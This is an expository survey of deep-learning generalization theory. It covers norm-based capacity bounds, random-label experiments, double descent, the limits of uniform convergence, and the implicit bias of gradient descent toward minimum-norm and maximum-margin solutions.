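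For many problems, limiting the trace norm seems more realistic than limiting the rank. A person's opinion of a film, for example, may depend on a few strong tastes and many weak ones, and a low trace norm permits many factors as long as their total influence is limited. A limit on the rank also makes the search harder, because it creates many local minima. With enough hidden units and a penalty on the norm, a local search over $U$ and $V$ can reach the best solution. People who use such models still choose a finite $H$, but only to save computation, and increasing it generally improves the predictions.

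Neyshabur and colleagues proposed that a wide ReLU network is likewise a finite approximation to an infinite network with a limited norm. That would account for their curves, since more units would mean a better approximation. But the image experiments had no added penalty on the norm, unlike the matrix models. The analogy therefore holds only if gradient descent favours a small norm by itself, which later researchers tested directly on matrix factorization.

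### Weight decay as a penalty on whole units

They then worked out what a preference for small weights would mean in a network with ReLU units. Take a single output, $f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,\max(u_j\cdot x,\,0)$. Their theorem concerns two ways of training it. One is ordinary weight decay on both layers, which minimizes

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\big(\lVert u_j\rVert^2 + v_j^2\big).$$

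The other penalizes only the absolute values of the output weights and limits the length of each unit's input weights:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{H}|v_j| \qquad\text{with } \lVert u_j\rVert \le 1 \text{ for every } j.$$

The theorem states that both lead to the same functions. The proof takes three steps.

1. Since $(\lVert u_j\rVert - |v_j|)^2$ cannot be negative, $\tfrac12(\lVert u_j\rVert^2 + v_j^2) \ge \lVert u_j\rVert\,|v_j|$, with equality when the two sizes are the same.
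2. Multiplying $u_j$ by a positive number $c$ and dividing $v_j$ by $c$ leaves the output of a ReLU network unchanged, and it leaves the product $\lVert u_j\rVert\,|v_j|$ unchanged too. Choosing $c = \sqrt{|v_j|/\lVert u_j\rVert}$ makes the two sizes equal. So the lowest penalty at which weight decay can obtain this unit's contribution is exactly $\lambda\lVert u_j\rVert\,|v_j|$. (If either size is zero, the unit contributes nothing and both can be zero.)
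3. Now rescale the unit so that $\lVert u_j\rVert = 1$. Its output weight becomes $v_j\lVert u_j\rVert$, and the absolute value of that is the same product. Allowing $\lVert u_j\rVert$ to be less than 1 makes no difference, because a shorter $u_j$ needs a larger $v_j$ for the same contribution. Both penalties therefore assign the same lowest cost to every function, and the same functions minimize the total.

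Suppose a unit has input weights of length 4 and an output weight of 1. Its weight decay penalty is $\tfrac12(16+1)\lambda = 8.5\lambda$. Rescaling the input weights to length 2 and the output weight to 2 reduces this penalty to $4\lambda$. If the input weights are instead rescaled to length 1, the output weight becomes 4, and the second penalty is also $4\lambda$.

L1 and L2 penalties on the output weights have very different effects. Replacing a hidden unit of output weight 1 with 100 copies of output weight 0.01 leaves the sum of absolute values at 1 but reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.01. An L2 penalty on the output layer alone therefore favors spreading the output over many units, and in an infinite network it leads to a kernel method with fixed features, like the ones in Neal's limit. The L1 penalty does not favor spreading, and it can concentrate the weight on a few units that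 suit the data. Ordinary weight decay can do the same because it acts on both layers, even though it penalizes only squares.

The theorem also shows why width need not do harm. In 2005, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had proposed an infinite model called the convex neural network. It contains every possible hidden unit with input weights of length at most 1, and training chooses the output weights under an L1 penalty. For $n$ training examples, it always has an optimal solution that uses at most $n+1$ units. A finite network with weight decay and more than $n$ hidden units therefore has the same optimum as the infinite one. With 2,000 training images, increasing the width beyond 2,001 units can't improve or worsen the best solution.

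All of this holds for the minimum of a loss that includes weight decay. The networks in the experiments were trained without weight decay, so the theorem applies to them only if training behaves approximately as if it were included. Neyshabur and colleagues presented this as a possibility and said they did not know what the hidden notion of complexity was.

### Norms for deeper networks

A network has many norms, and not all of them control capacity. In his doctoral thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur (2017) studied a large family of them. To compute each one, he took the $L_p$ norm of each unit's incoming weights, combined the results across the units of each layer with an $L_q$ norm, and multiplied the values for all the layers. His bound on the generalization gap doesn't depend on the width as long as $1/p + 1/q \ge 1$.

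| Measure of a layer's weights | $p$ | $q$ | Bound depends on width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of all squares | 2 | 2 | no |
| Largest total absolute weight into any unit | 1 | ∞ | no |
| Largest length of the weights into any unit | 2 | ∞ | yes |

Copying units shows why the last of these measures fails. If every unit in a hidden layer is replaced by 10,000 copies and each outgoing weight is divided by 10,000, the function stays the same, and so does the greatest length of the weight vector entering any unit of that layer. But the 10,000 weights of size $w/10{,}000$ that replace a weight $w$ have a length of only $w/100$, so the next layer's measure falls by a factor of 100. With enough copies, a network can fit any labels with an arbitrarily small norm, so a small norm does not guarantee good generalization. Copying does not change the other two measures. In the first,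 the copied layer's measure rises by a factor of 100, which cancels the fall in the next layer, and in the second, the total absolute weight stays the same.

The bounds therefore need not depend on width, but their dependence on depth is harder to remove. Neyshabur proved that if one limits only the overall size of the weights, the number of examples needed must in the worst case grow exponentially with the number of layers. He also showed that limiting how quickly the output can change with the input isn't enough, because the guarantee from that alone requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

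Another defect of the sum of squares as a measure of complexity is that it changes when a unit's incoming weights are multiplied by a positive constant and its outgoing weights are divided by it, even though the function stays the same. Neyshabur's path norm avoids this by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to the output and then combining the products of all the paths, so a unit with weights 4 and 1 counts the same as one with 2 and 2. Path-SGD, his version of gradient descent based on this norm, generalized better than SGD in his tests on fully connected and recurrent networks. This supports the idea that the choice of norm matters in practice, but it does not show that ordinary SGD keeps the path norm small.

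However many weights a linear model has, the gap between its training error and true risk is at most proportional to the length of the weight vector times the length of the inputs, divided by the square root of the number of training examples. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) was an attempt to prove a similar guarantee for networks, independent of depth as well as width. It reduced the dependence on depth, and under additional assumptions on the norms removed the dependence on both depth and width. It also showed that limiting only each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input, cannot in general remove the dependence on width.

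These bounds still contain a product of the norms of all the layers, which is usually enormous. Suppose a network has three layers of weights and 784 inputs between 0 and 1, and the absolute weights into each unit add up to 10. If it has 50,000 training examples, each with a margin of 10, a version of Bartlett's bound that Neyshabur quotes gives a bound on the error of about 18. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here. Bringing it down to 10% would take about 1.7 billion examples.

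Even a loose bound might rank networks correctly, and Neyshabur argued that norm-based measures could explain such trends. But large comparisons have since found that many of these measures predict poorly which of two trained networks generalizes better. Part of the norm hypothesis has held up well. Bartlett's theorem and its successors prove that a network of any width can generalize if its weights are small relative to its margins, and no later result has shown the number of weights to be the right measure of capacity. But researchers have not found a single norm that explains generalization in deep networks. A small norm also doesn't explain by itself why small-norm networks suit real data, although Musat's theorem linking weight norm to program length suggests one possible reason for a particular kind of transformer.

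Whether training finds weights with a small norm is a separate question, and the answer depends on the model and on which norm is measured. With the usual loss for classifiers, the weights of a network that fits its data perfectly can keep growing as long as training continues, so the norm can only be small relative to the margin. Mathematicians were first able to work out exactly which solutions gradient descent reaches in models that are linear in their inputs.

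## Networks that fit random labels

When Neyshabur and colleagues changed 5% of their labels at random, wide networks fitted the wrong labels and still generalized. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all the labels with random ones. They adapted a standard statistical test, which checks whether a method has found a real relationship by running it again on a copy of the data in which randomization has destroyed that relationship. In their copy, a photograph of a dog might carry the label "airplane", and nothing in the data could help a network classify a new photograph. Training hardly slowed down, although intuition suggested that it would slow badly or stall.

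### True labels and random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and the older AlexNet, on CIFAR-10, along with fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. They trained Inception with and without batch normalization. The networks had 1.2 to 1.7 million weights, or 24 to 35 for each of the 50,000 training images. The step size and other settings stayed the same when they switched to random labels. They also turned two regularizers on and off: weight decay and random cropping (a form of data augmentation). The table gives test accuracy in percent.

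| Network | Cropping and weight decay | Cropping only | Weight decay only | Neither | Random labels, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalization | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 | 10.61 |

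Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every run with true labels and at least 99.3% in every run with random ones. Networks trained on random labels had a test accuracy of about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Fitting the random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor.

In other runs, Zhang and colleagues gave each label some probability of being replaced by a random class. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every level of corruption. Test error rose steadily towards 90% as corruption increased, so the networks were still learning from the correct labels while memorizing the wrong ones.

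Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the images instead of the labels. They rearranged the pixels of all images in the same way, rearranged each image differently, or replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise. The networks fitted all of these too, although Zhang and colleagues gave no test accuracies for them. The networks fitted separately scrambled or pure-noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggested that noise images differ more from one another than two photographs of the same kind of object do, so they are easier to give different labels.

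The larger test used the full Inception V3 network and ImageNet, a collection with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. This test also included dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

| Labels | Regularizers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| True | Augmentation | 92.33% | 72.95% |
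| True | Weight decay | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| True | None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Random | Dropout, weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |
| Random | Weight decay | 87.81% | 0.12% |
| Random | None | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for generalization. The experiments support this if generalizing means doing far better than chance, since the network trained on ImageNet without explicit regularization reached 59.80% accuracy, about 600 times the chance rate. But removing the regularization lowered accuracy by 18 points and widened the generalization gap from 14 to 40 points. On CIFAR-10, Inception lost only about three points. Regularizers also did not reliably prevent memorization. With the usual weight decay, Inception and the deeper fully connected network still fitted all the random CIFAR-10 labels, though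 AlexNet failed to converge.

On CIFAR-10, architecture affected generalization more than the regularizers did. Without any regularizer, Inception and the three-layer fully connected network both fitted every true training label, but test accuracy was 14 points below training accuracy for Inception and 48 points below for the fully connected network. Both could also fit random labels, so that ability does not explain the difference between them.

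### Fitting any labels with 2n + d weights

Zhang and colleagues also proved how small a network can be and still fit anything. For any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions and any $n$ target values, some ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights produces exactly those values. It has the form

$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a\cdot z - b_j,\,0),$$

with $d$ weights in $a$, which all the units share, $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ output weights $w_j$. The construction goes as follows.

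1. Choose a direction $a$ along which all the points have different positions $x_i = a\cdot z_i$, and number the points in increasing order.
2. Put $b_1$ below $x_1$, and put every later $b_j$ between $x_{j-1}$ and $x_j$. Unit $j$ then responds to point $j$ and to all later points, but not to earlier ones.
3. Choose $w_1$ so that the first point gets the right value. Then choose $w_2$ to correct the second point, which cannot disturb the first, and continue to the end.

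Take three points at positions 1, 2 and 3 with labels 1, 0 and 1, and thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The first point requires $0.5w_1 = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$. The second requires $1.5\cdot 2 + 0.5w_2 = 0$, so $w_2 = -6$, and the third similarly gives $w_3 = 10$.

For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, the construction needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any of the trained networks. It works for every set of $n$ distinct points, whereas a VC dimension of $n$ requires the class to shatter only one such set. The theorem proves only that these weights exist, and the evidence that gradient descent can find weights that fit random labels comes from the experiments.

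### What the experiments rule out

A defender of the classical account could answer that training reaches only a small part of what an architecture can express. Zhang and colleagues called the size of that part the effective capacity. Their experiment tests this defence, in an argument that Sterkenburg and colleagues spell out:

1. If the set of functions that training can reach has low capacity, then training error is close to true risk for whichever function training returns, whatever the labels.
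2. With random labels in ten classes, the true risk is 90%.
3. Low effective capacity would therefore force the training error to be near 90% as well.
4. The training error was close to zero, so the reachable set has high capacity.
5. Restoring the true labels changes neither the network nor the training procedure. The reachable set stays the same, so its capacity cannot explain why Inception's gap is now 14 points instead of 90.

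A standard measure of capacity, the Rademacher complexity, closely resembles the experiment. For two classes it is

$$\hat R_n(\mathcal H) = \mathbb E_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is a coin flip worth $+1$ or $-1$ and $h$ takes values between $-1$ and $1$. It is the average score of the best-fitting function in $\mathcal H$ when the labels are random. If the class can fit nearly every random labelling, the value is near its maximum of 1, and the resulting bound on the gap is useless. Uniform stability has a similar problem. It measures how much replacing one training example can change the result in the worst case, so it has the same value for true and random labels.

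An account of generalization based on the data could still work. The reachable set contains every function that training might return for any labelling, but training on a given data set returns only one. That function's margins, weight size or description length may differ greatly between true and random labels, so a bound that uses one of these quantities could be small in one case and large in the other. Sterkenburg and colleagues report Mikhail Belkin's remark that the experiments do not rule out margin bounds of this kind. Zhang and colleagues doubted that the norm-based bounds known in 2016 explained their results, but the randomization test alone does not establish that those bounds fail to do so.

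*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), an update by Zhang and colleagues, turned the random-label experiment into a test for any proposed measure of generalization. A measure that has the same value on natural and randomized data cannot be a good one. Passing the test isn't enough, because a measure can distinguish these two extremes and still rank ordinary networks badly.

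### Patterns before noise

The experiments also leave open whether networks learn real photographs the same way they learn noise. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real data with training on noise, using fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional ones on CIFAR-10. They found that networks learn real data differently from noise, and that they learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize. They also found that some regularizers hinder memorization without preventing the network from learning from real data, which qualifies the low opinion of regularizers based on the 2016 experiments.

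This agrees with the finding by Caruana and colleagues in 2000 that a large network's predictions at first resembled those of small networks. It may also explain why early stopping helps on noisy data. But the order in which a network learns things doesn't determine what it predicts once it has fitted all the training data, and training often continues to that point, both in experiments like those of 2016 and in ordinary practice.

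Researchers disagree about whether ease of training helps explain why networks generalize. Zhang and colleagues argued that it doesn't, since training remains easy on random labels, where generalization is impossible. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) suggests that a network is most likely to generalize when it can be trained quickly. Networks take longer to train on random labels, which fits this view, though the difference was small.

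Networks do not always learn patterns before they memorize. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* describes two-layer networks, trained on modular arithmetic with heavy label noise, that memorized the noisy labels faster than the clean ones. The networks still formed an internal structure that captured the arithmetic, but fitting the noise kept it from showing in the output. The finding of Arpit and colleagues that patterns come first may therefore depend on images having simple features that determine most labels, since modular addition has no such features.

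Even training on random labels can teach a network something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks first learned random labels for CIFAR-10 images and then trained on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped with the second, but in other conditions it hurt because the later layers had become too specialized.

### Perfect fits to noisy data

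Real data sets contain wrong and ambiguous labels. Suppose that 10% of labels are unpredictable, in the sense that even the best possible classifier disagrees with 10% of the labels on new examples. A network that fits its training data perfectly has a training error of 0%. Its error on new data from the same source is at least 10%, so

$$\text{generalization gap} \ge 10\% - 0\% = 10 \text{ percentage points}.$$

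The gap stays at 10 points or more however many training examples there are, as long as the fit is perfect. A classical bound proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ falls below 10 points once $n$ is large enough, so no such bound can hold for this method. A bound of 12 points would still be informative, but it would have to take the noise level into account. The network can still be nearly optimal despite this gap. If it has learned the true pattern and departs from it only at the mislabelled training examples, its error on new data is close to the unavoidable 10%.

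Researchers call it benign interpolation when a model fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, and still predicts well. In *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018), Belkin and colleagues showed that kernel machines, like deep networks, can reach zero training error and generalize, and argued that the classical bounds cannot explain this. Zhang and colleagues had already fitted MNIST exactly with a Gaussian kernel and no regularization, and got a test error of 1.2%. Kernel machines have no trained hidden layers, so benign interpolation does not require learned features.

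A model that fits its training data perfectly can still predict poorly on new data, depending partly on the model's size. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues gradually increased the capacity of neural networks, decision trees and combinations of trees. Test error first fell and then rose, as the classical account predicts, until the model was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that point it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. Marco Loog and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that similar curves had been published decades earlier.

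Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are $n$ examples with $p$ independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the labels. Where many weight vectors fit equally well, take the shortest, which is the one gradient descent reaches in this model when it starts from zero. On average the noise then adds this much to the squared error on new data:

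$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ for } p < n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ for } p > n+1.$$

With 100 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the noise adds 1.0 to the error with 50 inputs, 10 with 90, 11 with 110, 1.0 with 200, and 0.11 with 1,000. When the number of inputs $p$ is close to the number of examples $n$, there is little freedom in how to fit the data, and reproducing the noise takes very large weights. With many more inputs than examples, small changes to many weights can reproduce it. The rest of the error comes from failing to match the true function, and whether extra inputs reduce it depends on whether they carry useful information.

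Alicia Curth and colleagues objected in 2023 that for several of the methods Belkin had tested, the second descent comes from measuring capacity badly. If one counts effective parameters instead, the curve returns to the classical U shape. Their analysis did not cover deep networks, but it makes double descent weaker evidence against the classical picture in general. Even apart from this objection, the curve describes when large models work but does not explain why training picks a good fit.

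### The failure of uniform convergence

After 2016, many theorists tried to save the classical approach, uniform convergence, by applying it only to the functions that training returns on realistic data rather than on random labels. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed problems in which even this fails. In these problems, gradient descent returns only classifiers with a true risk below some small $\varepsilon$, but the best upper bound that uniform convergence can give on the gap between true and training risk for this set of classifiers is more than $1-\varepsilon$.

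In a simplified version of their linear example, each input has a signal part that determines the label and thousands of coordinates of random noise. The trained weights pick up the signal but also keep a trace of each training example's noise. Suppose the signal adds 1 to the correct label's score. On a training example, the noise matches its stored trace and adds another 3, for a total of 4. On a new example, the noise matches no stored trace and adds about 0, so the score is about 1 and the prediction is still correct.

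If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the signal still adds 1 but the noise contributes $-3$, so the classifier gets all the reversed examples wrong. The reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. So for nearly every sample, gradient descent could have returned the classifier trained on the reversed sample, which is wrong on the whole original sample and right on almost all new data. Uniform convergence requires these two error rates to be close for every classifier in the set, and here they differ by almost 100 percentage points.

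*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* explains that this result is consistent with the classical theory, in which uniform convergence is necessary only for guarantees that cover every distribution. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that the result concerns gradient descent without explicit regularization, and that uniform convergence might still work with weight decay. The constructed problems don't prove that uniform convergence fails for real photographs. Other theorists have obtained informative bounds for some large networks by compressing them or averaging over many weight settings.

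In their 2021 update, Zhang and colleagues described tighter bounds, studies of implicit regularization and double descent as progress since their first version, but wrote that a full mathematical account was still a challenge.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Most of this work treats memorized noise as something to tolerate, but some exceptions are worth memorizing. An English speaker needs both the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the fact that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026), published in *Physical Review X* in November, analysed a model of learning both. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors. A hidden linear rule determines a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels, and coin flips determine the rest, which stand for facts. The learner isn't told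 which labels are which, and has to both recall the facts and apply the rule to new inputs.

A linear classifier cannot both learn the rule and fit the random labels well at any strength of regularization, but a kernel machine can. Its kernel is a function $K(\rho)$ of the scaled dot product $\rho$ of two inputs. In high dimensions, two different random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so $\rho$ is close to 0 and the kernel is approximately a straight line with slope $\mu_1^2 = K'(0)$. The machine learns the rule through this linear part. When an input is compared with itself, $\rho = 1$ and the kernel is higher than that line by $\mu_\star^2 = K(1)-K(0)-K'(0)$. This extra height acts as a spike at each training point, which can correct the prediction there while hardly changing it elsewhere.

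For squared error, Farné and colleagues found the regularization strength $\lambda$ that gives the lowest error on the rule. When the spike is not already too large, it satisfies

$$\lambda + \mu_\star^2 = \mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right).$$

The spike and the explicit penalty add together, so a larger spike reduces the penalty needed. With 10% of the labels random, the right-hand side is $0.94\,\mu_1^2$. If $\mu_\star^2$ equals this value, the best penalty is zero, and the machine recalls every fact while reaching the lowest rule error any of these kernels can achieve. With a smaller spike, reaching that error takes a positive penalty, and the machine then fails to recall some facts. With a larger spike, it recalls them all but learns the rule less well. For the kernel of random ReLU features, $\mu_\star^2$ is only about $0.36\,\mu_1^2$, so it needs a positive penalty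 to reach the lowest rule error.

Benign interpolation in this model therefore depends on matching the kernel to the amount of noise. With squared error and plentiful data, every such kernel also learns the rule more slowly than the best possible learner. Its rule error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n/d}$ rather than $1/(n/d)$, so halving the error takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. Farné and colleagues left open whether a network that learns its features could match the faster rate and still recall the facts. In *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers*, Saravanan later analysed when a transformer with trainable features can combine exact recall with the best possible rule.

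Farné and colleagues also trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with 1,228 of the 6,144 training images showing cars with random labels. They then froze each network's features and refitted only the output layer, with varying regularization. With random features, the output layer with the lowest test error on cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. Features learned by a two-layer convolutional network reduced this conflict between generalizing and memorizing, and with those of a four-layer network, the output layer with the lowest test error got every car label right. Farné and colleagues do not know how training produces such features, and they caution that depth alone may not explain the improvement.

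## What gradient descent selects in linear models

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For these models, mathematicians can often work out exactly which of the solutions that fit the data perfectly training will reach. Neyshabur and colleagues could only suggest that gradient descent favours a small norm even without a penalty on the norm, but for linear models there is a short proof.

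### The shortest perfect fit

Take the model $f(x) = w\cdot x$ with more weights than training examples, and train it on squared error. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

Whatever the errors are, this is a weighted sum of the training inputs $x_i$. The proof needs only that fact.

1. Start from $w = 0$. Every update adds a weighted sum of training inputs, so $w$ always remains such a sum.
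2. Suppose training converges to a perfect fit $w^*$, and let $v$ be any other perfect fit. For each example $v\cdot x_i = y_i = w^*\cdot x_i$, so $v - w^*$ is perpendicular to every training input.
3. Since $w^*$ is a sum of training inputs, $v - w^*$ is perpendicular to $w^*$ as well. By Pythagoras' theorem, $\lVert v\rVert^2 = \lVert w^*\rVert^2 + \lVert v-w^*\rVert^2$, so $v$ is longer than $w^*$.

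Gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm. If it starts from another point $w_0$, the same argument applied to $w - w_0$ shows that it reaches the perfect fit closest to $w_0$. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) points out that this result does not depend on the step size or the random batches, or on momentum if training starts from zero.

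Suppose the only training example is the input $(1,2)$ with label 5, so a perfect fit requires $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Gradient descent can only move the weights along the direction $(1,2)$, so it reaches a perfect fit at $(1,2)$ if it starts from $(0,0)$, and at $(3.4, 0.8)$ if it starts from $(3,0)$. Sign descent uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so it changes both weights by equal amounts. If its steps are very small, it goes from $(0,0)$ to $(5/3, 5/3)$. All three solutions fit the data perfectly, but for the new input $(1,0)$ they predict $1$, $3.4$ and $5/3$. Both the starting point and the optimizer are therefore part of the inductive bias.

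Mirror descent generalizes gradient descent by applying the gradient to a transformed copy of the weights:

$$\nabla\psi(w_{t+1}) = \nabla\psi(w_t) - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t).$$

The user chooses the convex function $\psi$. If it is half the squared length of $w$, this is ordinary gradient descent. If it is $\sum_i (w_i\log w_i - w_i)$, the transformed weights are the logarithms of the weights, so each step multiplies the weights by something instead of adding to them. The transformed weights now move only by sums of training inputs. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that if mirror descent reaches a perfect fit, it is the one that minimizes

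$$D_\psi(w,w_0) = \psi(w) - \psi(w_0) - \nabla\psi(w_0)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

a measure of distance from the start called the Bregman divergence. In the example, multiplicative updates from $(0.01, 0.01)$ end at about $(0.16, 2.42)$, while gradient descent from the same point ends at about $(1.00, 2.00)$. The multiplicative version puts nearly everything on the more useful input.

Steepest descent takes whichever step of a given size lowers the loss fastest, with a chosen norm measuring the size. Sign descent is steepest descent in the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute entry, and $(5/3, 5/3)$ is the perfect fit with the smallest L-infinity norm. When there is a single equation, steepest descent in any norm finds the perfect fit that is smallest in that norm, because the gradient always lies along the same line. With two examples and three weights, Gunasekar and colleagues found that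 steepest descent in a norm between L1 and L2 reached different solutions for different step sizes. Even as the steps shrank towards zero, it missed the solution of smallest norm. Steepest descent on squared error therefore has no simple general rule like the one for mirror descent.

### Classification and the maximum margin

The usual loss for classifiers, the logistic loss, is never exactly zero, so training has no perfect fit at which to stop. For an example $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = y\,w\cdot x$ is the example's unnormalized margin. If the data are separable, meaning that some $w$ makes every $m$ positive, the weights grow without limit during training, but the predicted labels depend only on the direction of $w$.

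Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, determined that direction. For any separable data set, any starting point and any sufficiently small step size,

$$w(t) = \hat w\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example $m \ge 1$. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The first term eventually dominates, so the direction of $w$ converges to that of $\hat w$. This is the maximum-margin separator, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Engineers had long computed it with a different method, the support vector machine.

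The hardest examples determine the result because the loss has an exponential tail:

1. For large $m$ the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to $e^{-m}$.
2. If two examples have $m = 5$ and $m = 10$, the harder one counts about 150 times as much. Once the weights have doubled in length, the values are 10 and 20, and it counts about 22,000 times as much.
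3. The updates thus come to consist almost entirely of the examples with the smallest margin. Since the weights keep growing, these updates eventually outweigh the starting point and everything learned early on.
4. The limiting direction is therefore a sum of the hardest examples with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin separator.

The same reasoning explains the logarithm. The smallest $m$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-m}$, so it grows like $\log t$.

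The direction of the weights converges very slowly. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the direction's distance from its limit falls only like $1/\log t$. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues used this to explain why training often keeps improving a classifier long after it gets every training example right. The loss on held-out data can rise at the same time, because each mistake adds more to the loss as the weights grow.

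A classifier can predict well long before it comes close to the limit, though. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that much earlier in training, gradient descent has a large enough margin on enough of the examples to generalize. The theorem about the limit also depends on the tail of the loss, and losses that fall off like a power of $m$ lead to a different bias.

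### A distribution of starting points

If the result of training on squared error depends on the initial weights, random initial weights produce a random result. Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) based a Bayesian method on this in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*. Like Hinton and van Camp, they trained a Gaussian distribution over the weights, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $SS^\top$, but they dropped the penalty for departing from the prior and minimized only the expected loss.

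Wenger and colleagues proved that in a linear model with more weights than examples, if gradient descent starts with $\mu$ and $S$ set to the prior, it ends at the zero-loss distribution closest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance. The square of that distance is the least average squared distance the weights must move to turn one distribution into the other. The updates to $\mu$ and to each column of $S$ are again sums of training inputs, so training removes the uncertainty in the directions those inputs span and leaves it unchanged in the others. The distribution therefore doesn't shrink to a single point, even though a single perfect fit would also have the lowest possible loss.

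For the equation $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ and a prior of width 1 around zero, the final distribution is centred at $(1,2)$. It has no spread along $(1,2)$ and a standard deviation of 1 in the perpendicular direction. The model predicts exactly 5 for the training input and $1 \pm 0.89$ for the input $(1,0)$. An ensemble of ordinary linear models trained from random draws from the prior has exactly this distribution, and the solution $(3.4, 0.8)$ is one possible member.

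With this prior, the result is also the exact Bayesian posterior for labels without noise. With a prior that is wider in some directions than in others, it generally isn't, because the distance that gradient descent implicitly minimizes weights every direction equally. For classification, Wenger and colleagues proved a similar theorem under the exponential loss, assuming that the hardest examples span the data. The mean, divided by $\log t$, approaches the maximum-margin vector, and the prior's uncertainty remains in directions the data don't cover. When they applied the method to image networks, test error was similar to that of standard training and uncertainty estimates were better, but they expected the bias in deep networks to be more complex than the theorem describes.

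### Steepest descent and boosting

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent does follow a general rule when the loss is exponential. On separable data, with small enough steps, it maximizes the smallest $m$ divided by the norm of the weights, using the same norm that defines its steps.

1. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin that any weight vector of norm 1 achieves. Moving in that vector's direction raises every $m$ at a rate of at least $\gamma$, so it lowers the loss $L$ at a rate of at least $\gamma L$. The steepest step does at least as well.
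2. The logarithm of the loss therefore falls by at least about $\gamma$ for each unit of distance travelled.
3. A loss that small is possible only if the smallest $m$ is at least $\gamma$ times the distance travelled, minus a constant.
4. Starting from zero, the norm of the weights cannot exceed the distance travelled. The smallest $m$ divided by the norm therefore approaches $\gamma$, the highest possible value.

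The norm can change the predictions even with a single training example. Suppose the input $(1,2)$ has the label $+1$:

| Norm | Method | What each step changes | Limiting direction | Label for $(3,-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Gradient descent | All weights, in proportion to the gradient | $(1,2)$ | $-1$ |
| L1 | Coordinate descent | Only the weight with the steepest slope | $(0,1)$ | $-1$ |
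| L-infinity | Sign descent | All weights, by the same amount | $(1,1)$ | $+1$ |

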